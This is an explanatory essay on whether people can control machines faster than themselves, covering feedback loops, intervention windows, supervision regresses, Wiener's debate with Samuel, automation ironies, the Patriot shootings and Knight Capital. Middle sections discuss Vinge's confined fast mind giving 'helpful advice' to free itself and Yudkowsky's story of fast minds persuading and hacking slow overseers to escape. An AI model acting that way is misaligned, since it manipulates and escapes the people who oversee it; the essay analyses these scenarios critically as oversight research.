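# Speed, human control, and machines that supervise machines

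## What does it take to control a machine faster than you?

People control a machine when they can see what it is doing and change what it is doing in time to prevent damage. A cook has time to take a pan off the heat. Automated equipment often leaves far less time, because software can place an order or open a valve before a person has read one line on a screen.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that speed alone can put a machine beyond human control, even when it is no more intelligent than the person in charge, because people may understand what a fast machine is doing only after it has finished. The usual remedy is a second machine, quick enough to watch the first and stop it, but the second machine may need a supervisor too. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem argued in 1964 that people who check machines with other machines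 may only think they are in control.

### Sensing, comparing, acting

A thermostat is one of the simplest controllers. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it compares that setting with a sensor's reading of the room temperature. If the room is too cold, it switches the heating on. The warmer room changes the next reading, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this feedback, or closed-loop control, because the result of each action informs the next. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020), a lecture for engineering students, contrasts it with open-loop control, which means making a plan and executing it. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs from six to eight regardless of the room's temperature.

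The governor that James Watt adapted for his steam engine in 1788 does a similar job mechanically. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. The faster it runs, the further the weights swing out, closing the steam valve and slowing the engine. According to teaching material from the University of Illinois, the governor combines sensing, actuation and control in a single device. Other systems use separate parts, with a sensor that measures, a controller that selects a response and an actuator that carries it out. A person can fill any of these roles, and a driver fills all three, using eyes, brain and foot.

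Control fails if any one of its parts is missing. This is easy to forget because the most visible part is usually the actuator, such as a stop button or an emergency brake. Wiener illustrated the point with a medical comparison. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he cannot properly sense his body's position. A paralysed patient may know exactly how he is falling but be unable to move. Similarly, an operator can have a stop button but not know when to press it, or watch a failure unfold without the authority to halt anything.

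*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this division into a framework for human oversight of AI systems. It models oversight as a control loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and it sets separate conditions for knowing and for acting. Knowing requires that the relevant cues are available and that the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. Acting requires that the overseer has authority, skill and willingness, and that the intervention is feasible at that moment. One example is a hospital tool that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans. A doctor who can see that the tool's flags have become unreliable, but who cannot override them or suspend the tool, meets only the conditions for knowing.

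### The timing condition

A loop takes time to go round. The delay between an event and the response to it is the *latency*, and for a supervisor it has three parts: noticing that something has happened, working out what it means, and doing something about it. Against this stands the *intervention window*, the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm any longer. Intervention works only if

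*time to detect + time to understand + time to act < intervention window*

Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond to a wall across the road: half a second to notice it, 0.7 seconds to grasp that the road is blocked and 0.3 seconds to reach the brake. The car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) and needs 60 metres to stop once braking starts, so the driver must brake at least 60 metres from the wall. If the wall comes into view at 120 metres, the driver has two seconds to respond. The car travels 45 metres before braking starts and stops with 15 metres to spare. If fog hides the wall until it is 90 metres away, the driver has only one second to respond and hits the wall without having made any mistake.

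The same driver in the same fog is safe at half the speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 15 metres a second the car stops in only 15 metres. That leaves the driver 75 metres, or five seconds, to respond. Halving the speed gives the driver five times as long to respond, even with the same reaction time.

Suppose a program carries out one action every millisecond and has a fault that becomes irreversible after 20 actions. The window for stopping it is 20 milliseconds. A person with a latency of 1.5 seconds responds after 1,500 actions, a latency 75 times as long as the window. Practice might halve the latency, but it would still be more than 37 times as long as the window. A device that checks the program every millisecond and can stop it within another millisecond has time to spare. Telling people to pay attention can't close a gap this large, so the designer has to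 widen the window, for instance by holding each action in a queue before it takes effect, or give the job of stopping the program to something faster than a person.

So a machine's speed matters only through how much time it leaves people to intervene. A program that makes a thousand changes a second to a document is easy to control if the owner keeps yesterday's copy and can restore it in the morning. A slow process can leave no time at all if its first detectable sign comes late, as with a leak behind a wall that nobody monitors. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat the interval between a cue and the possible failure as a limit on timely intervention. They also describe monitoring as gathering evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who waits to be surer therefore has less time left to act.

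How quickly an overseer must act also depends on which harm they are trying to prevent. In the hospital case, a radiologist has to correct a wrong report before anyone uses it to treat the patient. A safety officer who tracks the tool's error rate over several weeks will be too late to help that patient but may still protect later patients. Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's work real-time oversight and the safety officer's work, which leads to retraining or redesign, systemic oversight. People who can't control a machine's individual acts can still control how it behaves from month to month, provided that no single act does irreparable harm.

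### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* if the machine needs their approval for each action, *on the loop* if they watch the machine and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if they can't approve or stop its actions in time.

Suppose a program makes payments for a bank, with a clerk in the loop who must approve each one. The timing condition then holds by design, because the program waits while the clerk thinks. But the program can go no faster than the clerk can read, so the bank will be tempted to hurry the clerk. At a thousand approvals an hour, the clerk has 3.6 seconds for each, and the approval is a real control only if that is enough time to understand a payment.

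A clerk is on the loop when payments go out unless the clerk stops them. If the bank holds every payment for ten minutes, the clerk has a fair chance of stopping a bad one. If each payment becomes final within 20 milliseconds, the clerk has no time to react and is out of the loop, even with the same stop button and job description. Gaube and colleagues warn about this kind of arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

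Even if nobody at the bank can intervene while the program runs, the bank can still limit its payments to £10,000 a day beforehand and install a device that refuses anything above the limit. This is *control by advance rule*, which means fixing beforehand what a process may do and having a device enforce it. *Control by intervention* means watching a process and correcting it while it runs. An advance rule lets people do their thinking before the program starts, when they may have days or weeks for it. Gaube and colleagues recognise both kinds of control, since they say that policies can settle an intervention in advance or an expert can work it out on the spot. They think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI models interact, and that such systems might also need guardrails before deployment.

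Control by an advance rule differs from open-loop control. A Pearson control textbook defines an open-loop controller as one that does not use measurements of the output it controls. The bank's limiting device measures every payment, so its loop is closed. The loop runs at machine speed, and people set the standard beforehand but take no part in the loop. The occupants of a house likewise control its temperature by setting a rule in advance, which the thermostat carries out using feedback.

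The bank gives up the chance to judge each case as it arises. Whoever writes the rule has to describe problems before seeing them, and a limit on the daily total doesn't stop a small payment to the wrong person.

### Two ways to add a supervisor

The limiting device is a *supervisor*, a person or machine that checks another machine and can stop or correct it. One that only checks and reports is a *monitor*. Supervisors can fail too, so an engineer can add another in either of two places.

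A smoke alarm shows the difference between backing up a machine and supervising it. A householder can back up the alarm by hanging a second one in the same room, which may sound if the first fails. To supervise the alarm, the householder can fit a circuit that tests it and beeps when its battery runs low. The circuit checks only the alarm and cannot detect smoke.

A second alarm in the room gives another chance of catching the fire, but it helps much less if both alarms run off the same mains supply and the fire cuts the power. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards together. When more than one supervisor can stop a machine, somebody also has to decide what happens if they disagree. The testing circuit gives people a chance to repair the alarm before anyone needs it, but the circuit also needs testing, and so does whatever tests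 it. This series, in which every supervisor needs a supervisor of its own, is the *regress of supervision*.

A second alarm has to respond to a fire as fast as the first one, but the battery test can be slower, because a flat battery does harm only if a fire breaks out before somebody replaces it, and fires are rare. This gives some reason to hope that people could keep control of a fast machine by supervising its supervisor at a human pace. There is less reason for hope where the supervisor's own decision is final. If a checking program approves the bank's payments and nobody can reverse an approval, a wrong one does its damage in milliseconds. A person reviewing the program can correct it for future payments but can't undo the damage.

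### When a regress defeats its purpose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last member, in which each member leads to the next. Some regresses are harmless. Every natural number has a successor, so the series never ends, but three doesn't depend on four to be a number.

The entry also gives a less comfortable case. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna, who had to borrow it from Craig, who had to borrow it from Devi. If the chain stops somewhere, Anne's sugar came from the last lender, who is now a bag short. If it never stops, everyone has borrowed and nobody is short, so Anne has a bag of sugar from nowhere. Unlike the numbers, each member of this series gets what it has from the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such explanations *transmissive*, a term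 it takes from the philosopher Bob Hale. An endless series of them arguably never explains why there is any sugar at all.

The Roman poet Juvenal famously asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. Wieland, in *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas*, reconstructs this regress of supervision in two ways. In the first, every unreliable person has a guard and every guard is unreliable. That would take infinitely many guards, and the world has a limited number (Wieland supposes 19), so some unreliable person must go unguarded. This is a limited problem, because the other guards can still do their work. The second version is more serious. It adds the premise that hiring a guard does not get anyone guarded unless somebody guards the guard first. Each hire then creates another task that must be done before it, so hiring guards never gets anybody guarded.

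The argument depends on that added premise, which is usually false when the goal is protection. A night watchman who stays awake nine nights in ten protects the warehouse on those nights whether or not anyone checks on him, because he can spot intruders himself.

Suppose an owner's only reason to believe that a watchman is awake is an inspector's report, the only reason to believe the inspector is a second inspector's report, and so on. Each report then gets all its credibility from the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Graham Priest about an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the next one makes it so. The whole row could be active or passive, and nothing in the set-up settles which. Supervisors whose only credentials come from one another are in a similar position, since their favourable reports could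 come from sound supervisors or from supervisors that all share one fault.

Real hierarchies have to stop somewhere, so an owner needs another basis for confidence. One option is to rely on a *trusted base*, the part of a supervised system that nothing else checks while it runs and on which every other check depends. Confidence in that part has to come from something else, such as an inspection beforehand. The other option is to have several machines check each other, for example in a circle, but then the owner needs some reason to think that they will not all go wrong together.

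Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that some regresses are objectionable only because they are extravagant, so judging them means weighing their drawbacks against their benefits. One drawback of a hierarchy of supervisors is the time it takes, which can be a problem even when the hierarchy is finite. If each layer needs six milliseconds and has to finish before the next begins, a window of 20 milliseconds has room for three layers.

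## Can a machine that is only faster escape human control?

Wiener disputed the claim that a machine's makers can step in at any time to change its course, since people may step in too late. Many people in 1960 believed this claim because the makers had put into the machine everything that came out of it, and they concluded that a machine could never get out of hand.

### Wiener's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

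1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people and carry out the details more precisely.
2. People may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished.
3. Understanding that comes after the event cannot prevent the damage.
4. People can therefore lose effective control of a machine that is no more intelligent than they are.

In the second premise, Wiener concedes that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". He denies only that they can count on doing so before the machine finishes its work, or even within any given number of years. He argues that their understanding has to keep pace with the machine to prevent disasters.

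One of his examples is a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. The owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day more than it can sell, six months' surplus comes to about 1.8 million. An owner who counted the stock every week would have found a surplus of 70,000 and stopped the line. The loss is the daily surplus multiplied by the delay.

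Nothing in this factory is fast by a computer's standards, and the owner can stop it whenever he likes. But the bottles pile up faster than he learns about them, and this ruins him. He resembles the ataxic patient in Wiener's medical comparison, whose muscles work but who cannot feel that he is falling.

Wiener makes a similar point with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The sorcerer comes home just in time. Wiener remarks that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the right spell. The broom has no intelligence, but it could drown him by filling the room before he found the spell, even if it carried water no faster than he could.

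The essay also makes an argument about learning, which is easy to confuse with the one about speed. Wiener describes a program that played checkers (draughts) by assigning numerical weights to factors such as mobility and pieces gained. It compared its wins with its losses and revised the weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener thought that such machines escape "completely effective control" because their designers no longer understand many of the steps that lead to their conclusions. A slow machine could be just as hard to understand. In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), the journalist Doug Hill calls speed the most basic of Wiener's reasons for fearing a loss of control, but not the only one.

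### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the checkers program, as Wiener notes in his later book *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). Samuel answered the essay in *Science* four months after it appeared. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces only what people have put into it, apart from an occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have were either specified in advance by the programmer or derived from those by rules the programmer also wrote.

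The remark about genies had some basis. Wiener retells a story from the *Arabian Nights* about a genie who has vowed to kill the man who frees him, and that genie certainly has a will. But Wiener used these stories mainly to show that magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father uses a magic paw to wish for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

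Samuel's reply doesn't refute the timing argument, because that argument doesn't assume the machine has a will. The bottle factory has no will, and it bankrupts its owner by following his instructions perfectly. People can make mistakes when they specify their intentions in advance, and they then need time to correct them. The outcome was already implicit in the instructions, but that doesn't help much. The rules of arithmetic fix the product of two long numbers, but someone who knows the rules still has to do the multiplication to find it. Samuel likewise had to watch his program play to learn what moves it would make.

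His exception for malfunctions also becomes more important as machines get faster. A machine that goes wrong once in a million operations has a fault every 11 or 12 days if it runs at one operation a second, but about every 17 minutes if it runs at a thousand operations a second.

Samuel kept this view in his later writing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener in his later years of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified". Samuel preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener said the danger was human stupidity embodied in a machine and ruled out the machine having a will of its own.

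According to the same drafts, computers are a million times as fast as the brain. If that were enough to defeat human control, twenty years of such computers should have produced many disasters, so Samuel's experience does count against the claim that speed alone removes control. But his own account of those years suggests a reason for the lack of disasters. He wrote that the automatic factory had been slow to arrive because people had underestimated the problems of connecting computers to the real world. Computers had mainly stored and processed information. When a computer only supplies information, people can act on it at their own pace.

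Wiener assigned blame much as Samuel did. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand if people were unrealistic about them, and he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". Diligence helps people write better instructions, but it doesn't give them more time to correct the machine once it is running.

### Minds that are only faster

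In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one but faster. Strong superhumanity would take more than speed. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

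Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar category, speed superintelligence, for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours and order a replacement while it fell. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. Bostrom's estimate of several hours is somewhat high, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is 75 minutes at that speed.

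The emulation in Bostrom's story doesn't catch the cup, and couldn't with an arm that moved at ordinary speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, mentions that such a mind might cope with a slow world by being very small or by living in a virtual one. In *Golem XIV*, Lem had also imagined computers superior to people only in speed.

Vinge uses weak superhumanity to argue that locking up a fast mind would not work. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally free them.

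Three years for the prisoner are about 95 seconds for the masters, hardly enough time to read the advice, let alone follow it. If they take a minute to read a message and reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for the answer. That much time to think about each message is a great advantage in an argument. But the prisoner can leave only if the masters act, and they can take as long as they like or do nothing. So the plan's success depends on their judgement as well as the prisoner's speed.

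Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts all of humanity in the prisoner's position. People work out that they are living in a simulation and that slow-witted aliens outside it are signalling to them by making stars brighten and dim. The signals arrive so slowly that people have ten years to study each frame. They eventually persuade the aliens to give them internet access, break into some alien computers, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials sent by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build more machines. Three alien days, or half a billion human years, pass between the aliens' first words and the end of the story, so the humans are about 60 billion times faster.

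The humans also have an average IQ of 140, and the narrator says they are smarter than the aliens as well as faster. Even so, they depend on alien hands until their own machines are running and they can "do things at a reasonable speed". The story shows how a fast mind might use a slow world. But a civilisation of Vinge's dogs might have achieved nothing in the same half billion years, so the story cannot show how far speed alone would have taken the humans.

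### A thousandfold speed-up

A thousandfold speed-up is modest by these standards. Suppose a machine does office work exactly as well as a competent employee, but a thousand times faster. During its supervisor's eight-hour day, it does 8,000 hours of work, or four years' worth at 2,000 working hours a year, including six months' worth during her one-hour lunch break. Between five in the afternoon and nine the next morning, it does another eight years' work.

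The supervisor could have written any page of this work herself, but there is too much of it for her to check. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work herself, she needs 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time reading, to check one day's output. By the end of the day she has checked one per cent of it, and a mistake made at the start of the day may already have what would be four years of further work at her pace built on it.

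The firm could hire 100 supervisors, who together could keep up with the checking during office hours, but none of them would react faster than she does. *Superintelligence 5* observes that organisations are often slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee may try to stop the thief, but no faster than any other person would. The company helps by thinking about theft beforehand, perhaps for months, and placing someone there who is ready to respond.

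Much work also involves waiting for things the machine cannot speed up. An employee might spend 90 hours of a 100-hour project thinking and writing, and the other ten waiting for laboratory tests. The machine finishes the 90 hours' work in about five and a half minutes but still has to wait ten hours for the tests, so the whole project goes only about ten times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. During those ten hours, a person can look at what the machine has done so far.

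A wait for approval would give people the same opportunity, but this one is optional, and the owner loses half a year of the machine's work for each hour of delay. The owner is therefore strongly tempted to let the machine carry on without asking, even though the supervisor can't keep up with it. Wiener expected difficulties of this sort whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster.

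### Calculators and trading programs

Speed alone does not necessarily put a machine beyond human control. People still control calculators, even though a calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers before a person has written down the first digit, too fast for anyone to stop it halfway.

A calculator displays a number, and nothing else happens until somebody uses that number. An engineer who doubts the result can work it out another way before the builders pour any concrete. A hurried nurse can still do harm by injecting the displayed drug dose without thinking, but the nurse decided to trust the calculator and had time to decide otherwise.

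Trading programs also do arithmetic, but they can send their results straight to an exchange as orders to buy or sell. Technology and Society links Wiener's argument to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share averages fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. Computerised trading programs were later blamed for the chain reaction. A person could have checked any one of the sums behind those orders, just as the engineer can check the calculator, but the orders went through without that check.

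Wiener warns against using a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. His warning concerns irrevocability as well as speed. A calculator is fast, but anyone can clear its answer.

### Pausing, slowing and replaying

A program's owner can often pause it, run it at a thousandth of its normal speed, or record what it does and replay the recording later. At a thousandth of its speed, the office machine works at the pace of an ordinary employee, and its supervisor can watch it work.

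It is also no longer worth much more than an ordinary employee. As a compromise, the machine could do eight hours' work, which takes it about 29 seconds, and then pause for an hour while the supervisor reads the results. It would then produce eight hours' work in slightly more than an hour, making it about eight times as fast as an employee instead of a thousand times. The supervisor could save time by reading only a sample, but she would miss any mistake outside it. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. An owner who pauses a machine while rivals leave theirs running will feel the same pressure.

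One great advantage of regular pauses is that the machine stops even if the supervisor hasn't noticed anything wrong. The stop button was no use to the owner of the bottle factory because someone had to notice a problem before pressing it.

Replaying one full day of the machine's work at human speed would take four working years, so in practice people replay only the parts they have some reason to suspect. A replay also doesn't undo the machine's effects on the world. The owner can restore files from a copy, but if the machine has sent 5,000 wrong letters to customers, pausing it only stops it from sending more. A recording may show why the letters were wrong and help prevent the same mistake next month. Gaube and colleagues call this slower kind of control systemic oversight.

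People can therefore fully control a machine by pausing and replaying it if all its effects stay in its own memory or wait in a queue until someone releases them. Pausing and replaying help much less if the machine sends its results out immediately.

### Whether speed stays separate from quality

A faster machine may also be a better one. A chess program usually finds better moves when it has more time to look ahead, and speeding it up has the same effect. But each position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead means examining about 30 times as many positions, and looking two moves further means examining about 900 times as many. Running a thousand times faster therefore lets a program that examines every possibility see only about two moves further, one by each player. Programs that discard hopeless lines early gain more.

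Greater speed could also have made the checkers program more skilled, by letting it learn from more games in the same evening. Even so, Wiener found the program clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy at every stage. He suggested a second search for a strategy to use when few pieces remained, which would change the program's method as well as the amount of computing.

A fast machine can improve by trial and error only if it sometimes produces something good and can recognise it. The checkers program had legal moves to choose from, and it could tell a win from a loss. Vinge's dog presumably can't recognise a good idea about calculus, so running its mind faster would not help it find one.

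Even people who recognise good ideas may get less and less from extra work. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, attributed this to scientists doing the simple experiments first, so that each later one is harder. Adding scientists is not the same as speeding one up, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that 8,000 hours of thought are worth 8,000 times as much as one.

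One could also argue that quality is a kind of speed, since a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every instruction in a chess program. If the program examines 100 million positions a second and the person examines one, the person would need about 14 working years to reproduce one second of its search. The person would arrive at the same excellent move but might have no idea why it was good. A supervisor needs to understand a program's steps, which is different from being able to carry them out.

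Whether the office machine is only faster than its supervisor depends on whether they get the same hours of work or the same deadline. If each spends 8,000 hours on a task, they do equally well. If each has one day, the machine has the equivalent of four years to compare alternatives and correct its mistakes, so its work will probably be better. *Superintelligence 5* compares intelligence with baking, where a person can improve by baking faster or by baking better cakes. A baker who works ten times as fast can also serve a better cake, by baking ten before the party and choosing the best.

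A supervisor always has a limited time to intervene, measured in seconds or days by the clock. A mind that is only faster will therefore tend to perform like a cleverer one in any contest against a supervisor, such as the prisoner's attempt to persuade the masters.

Wiener's conclusion still holds if extra speed brings extra skill, because the extra skill doesn't help the supervisor. But this link between speed and skill makes fast minds poor examples of what speed alone can do. The bottle factory and the enchanted broom are better examples because neither thinks.

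### What the argument needs besides speed

Speed can stop people from intervening only if the machine acts on the world without waiting for them, as a trading program does. The resulting damage lasts only if it is irreversible or builds up faster than people can repair it.

An airbag meets all these conditions. It inflates within a few hundredths of a second, and nobody can stop it halfway or undo the effect. Few drivers would say that it had escaped their control, because it does what they want. They control it through a rule set in advance rather than by intervening. This becomes dangerous if the airbag is faulty or its designers have chosen the wrong moment for it to inflate. Wiener likewise concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want.

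*God and Golem, Inc.* explains why that is difficult. People usually reach their goals through feedback that "goes through us". They compare each intermediate result with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. This means they need to see only a certain distance ahead, and can deal with new difficulties as they arise. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished, its designer has to foresee every stage before it starts.

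Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric sensors, unless it had a handle he could use to take over if the car headed for a tree. But he wrote in his 1960 essay that a driver may hit a wall before he can stop the car, so the handle might not have saved him.

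## How well do people supervise processes faster than themselves?

Wiener's handle would help only a driver who was watching the road, realised that the car had gone wrong and could still steer it. Professional operators often don't meet these conditions, even when they have plenty of time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

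### What automation leaves for people to do

The argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. He automates every task he knows how to automate, which leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support. Their main job is to watch the automatic controls and take over if something goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the temperature swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a computer do the job may have become inexperienced again. If the temperature swings after he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged an adjustment. He also takes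 over only when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people most easily remember what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never learn those skills.

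Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over from a computer in an emergency doesn't get that time. Suppose a fault leaves ten minutes to prevent damage. An operator who has been running the plant by hand might diagnose the fault in two minutes, but one who has been watching a computer run it might need 15 minutes just to catch up, which is too late even if both respond to the alarm equally quickly.

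According to Bainbridge, studies of vigilance show that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to monitor the process, but asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed at Detroit because its flaps and slats, movable surfaces on the wings, were in the wrong position for take-off. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) reports that the crew relied on an automatic warning that failed, and that only one person survived.

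Bainbridge also argues that monitoring a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task", partly because of the computer's speed. If people can fully specify the rules for a decision, a computer can apply them faster than an operator and take more measurements into account. The operator therefore can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging those decisions either.

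Operators could check the details if the computer made its decisions by methods they understood and at a rate they could follow. Bainbridge accepts that this may be less efficient. Otherwise, her advice depends on how quickly failures develop. Operators can shut down a process by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If they have less time, thoroughly practised emergency responses may give them more. Failures that develop within seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors, require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge says they shouldn't build the plant.

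She suggests that operators keep up their skills by running the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by practising on a simulator. Operators at one automated plant seem to have arranged such practice for themselves, since managers had to be present at night to stop them switching the process to manual. Simulators are less help with unforeseen faults, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. Automated systems that rarely need their operators may therefore require the most spending on training.

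### Losing track of the machine

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying rules. They varied how much of each decision the program made, then had it fail. People who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide without it. People lost track less if they had kept some control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost track mainly because they had gone from doing the task to passively following it.

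These people lost what psychologists call *situation awareness*. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) explains that Endsley and Kiris divided this awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In the navigation experiment, automation mainly reduced understanding. People had often noticed the relevant facts but were less clear about what they meant for the task. An operator in this state can look at the right screen and still take a long time to decide what to do.

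Kaber and Endsley later looked for a division of labour that would keep people involved. Thirty students played a computer game in which they had to eliminate as many boxes as possible before the boxes, which moved at different speeds, reached the centre of the screen. The game had ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In some runs the automation failed three times and left the student in control for a minute. In others the experimenters froze the game and asked the students what was happening.

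The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to devise strategies, and let the most slip through when they did everything by hand. It seems best to automate the work and leave the decisions to people, but this doesn't help with a machine that is useful because it makes a thousand decisions a second.

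People also pay less attention to machines that rarely fail. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Raja Parasuraman and others in which people without pilot training used a flight simulator. They detected more than 70 per cent of engine problems when they checked the engines themselves, but far fewer when an automatic system did the checking and they had to catch its mistakes while steering and managing fuel. The decline disappeared when their only job was to watch the automatic system.

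This suggests that people can catch an automatic system's mistakes, at least in a fairly short session, but stop looking when other work needs their attention. That is fairly reasonable if the system is reliable. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. An operator working 2,000 hours a year would wait an average of 5,000 years to see one failure.

Operators without other work may think about something else. In another simulator study, by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, pilots were more likely to think about unrelated things when the automation did more and they were not interacting with it. Its designers might have hoped pilots would use the free time to plan ahead.

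Automation can make a developing fault harder to see. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose engine gradually failed over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't notice anything until the autopilot also failed, when most of the time available to intervene had passed. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned of this problem and recommended that automatic controls also monitor for unusual changes and fail in an obvious way.

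Automation doesn't always make supervision worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which people controlled a simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit, where it relieved them of some work. Short experiments with students also can't show what happens to professionals over several years. But the experiments show people losing track of processes that were slow enough to follow, mainly because they had too little to do or too much else to look at.

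### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

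According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado had not answered the system's electronic request to identify itself. The unit was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, which limited its access to wider information about aircraft in the area. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, to fire early and to trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

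A minute is 40 times as long as the driver in the fog needed to react to the wall. The crew could easily have decided against firing in that time, but they first needed a reason to think the system was wrong. Almost everything they knew about the object came from the system they were supposed to be checking. Waiting was also dangerous because a real missile could have killed them.

In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that training had taught its operators to trust the software. This made sense for defence against a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the system had mistaken only one mission in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine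 real ones, and operators who trusted it completely would have fired at all 13. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty software update. According to a 2013 order against the company by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers that sent orders to the market. When the market opened, customers' orders activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders even after they had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, the company made more than four million trades.

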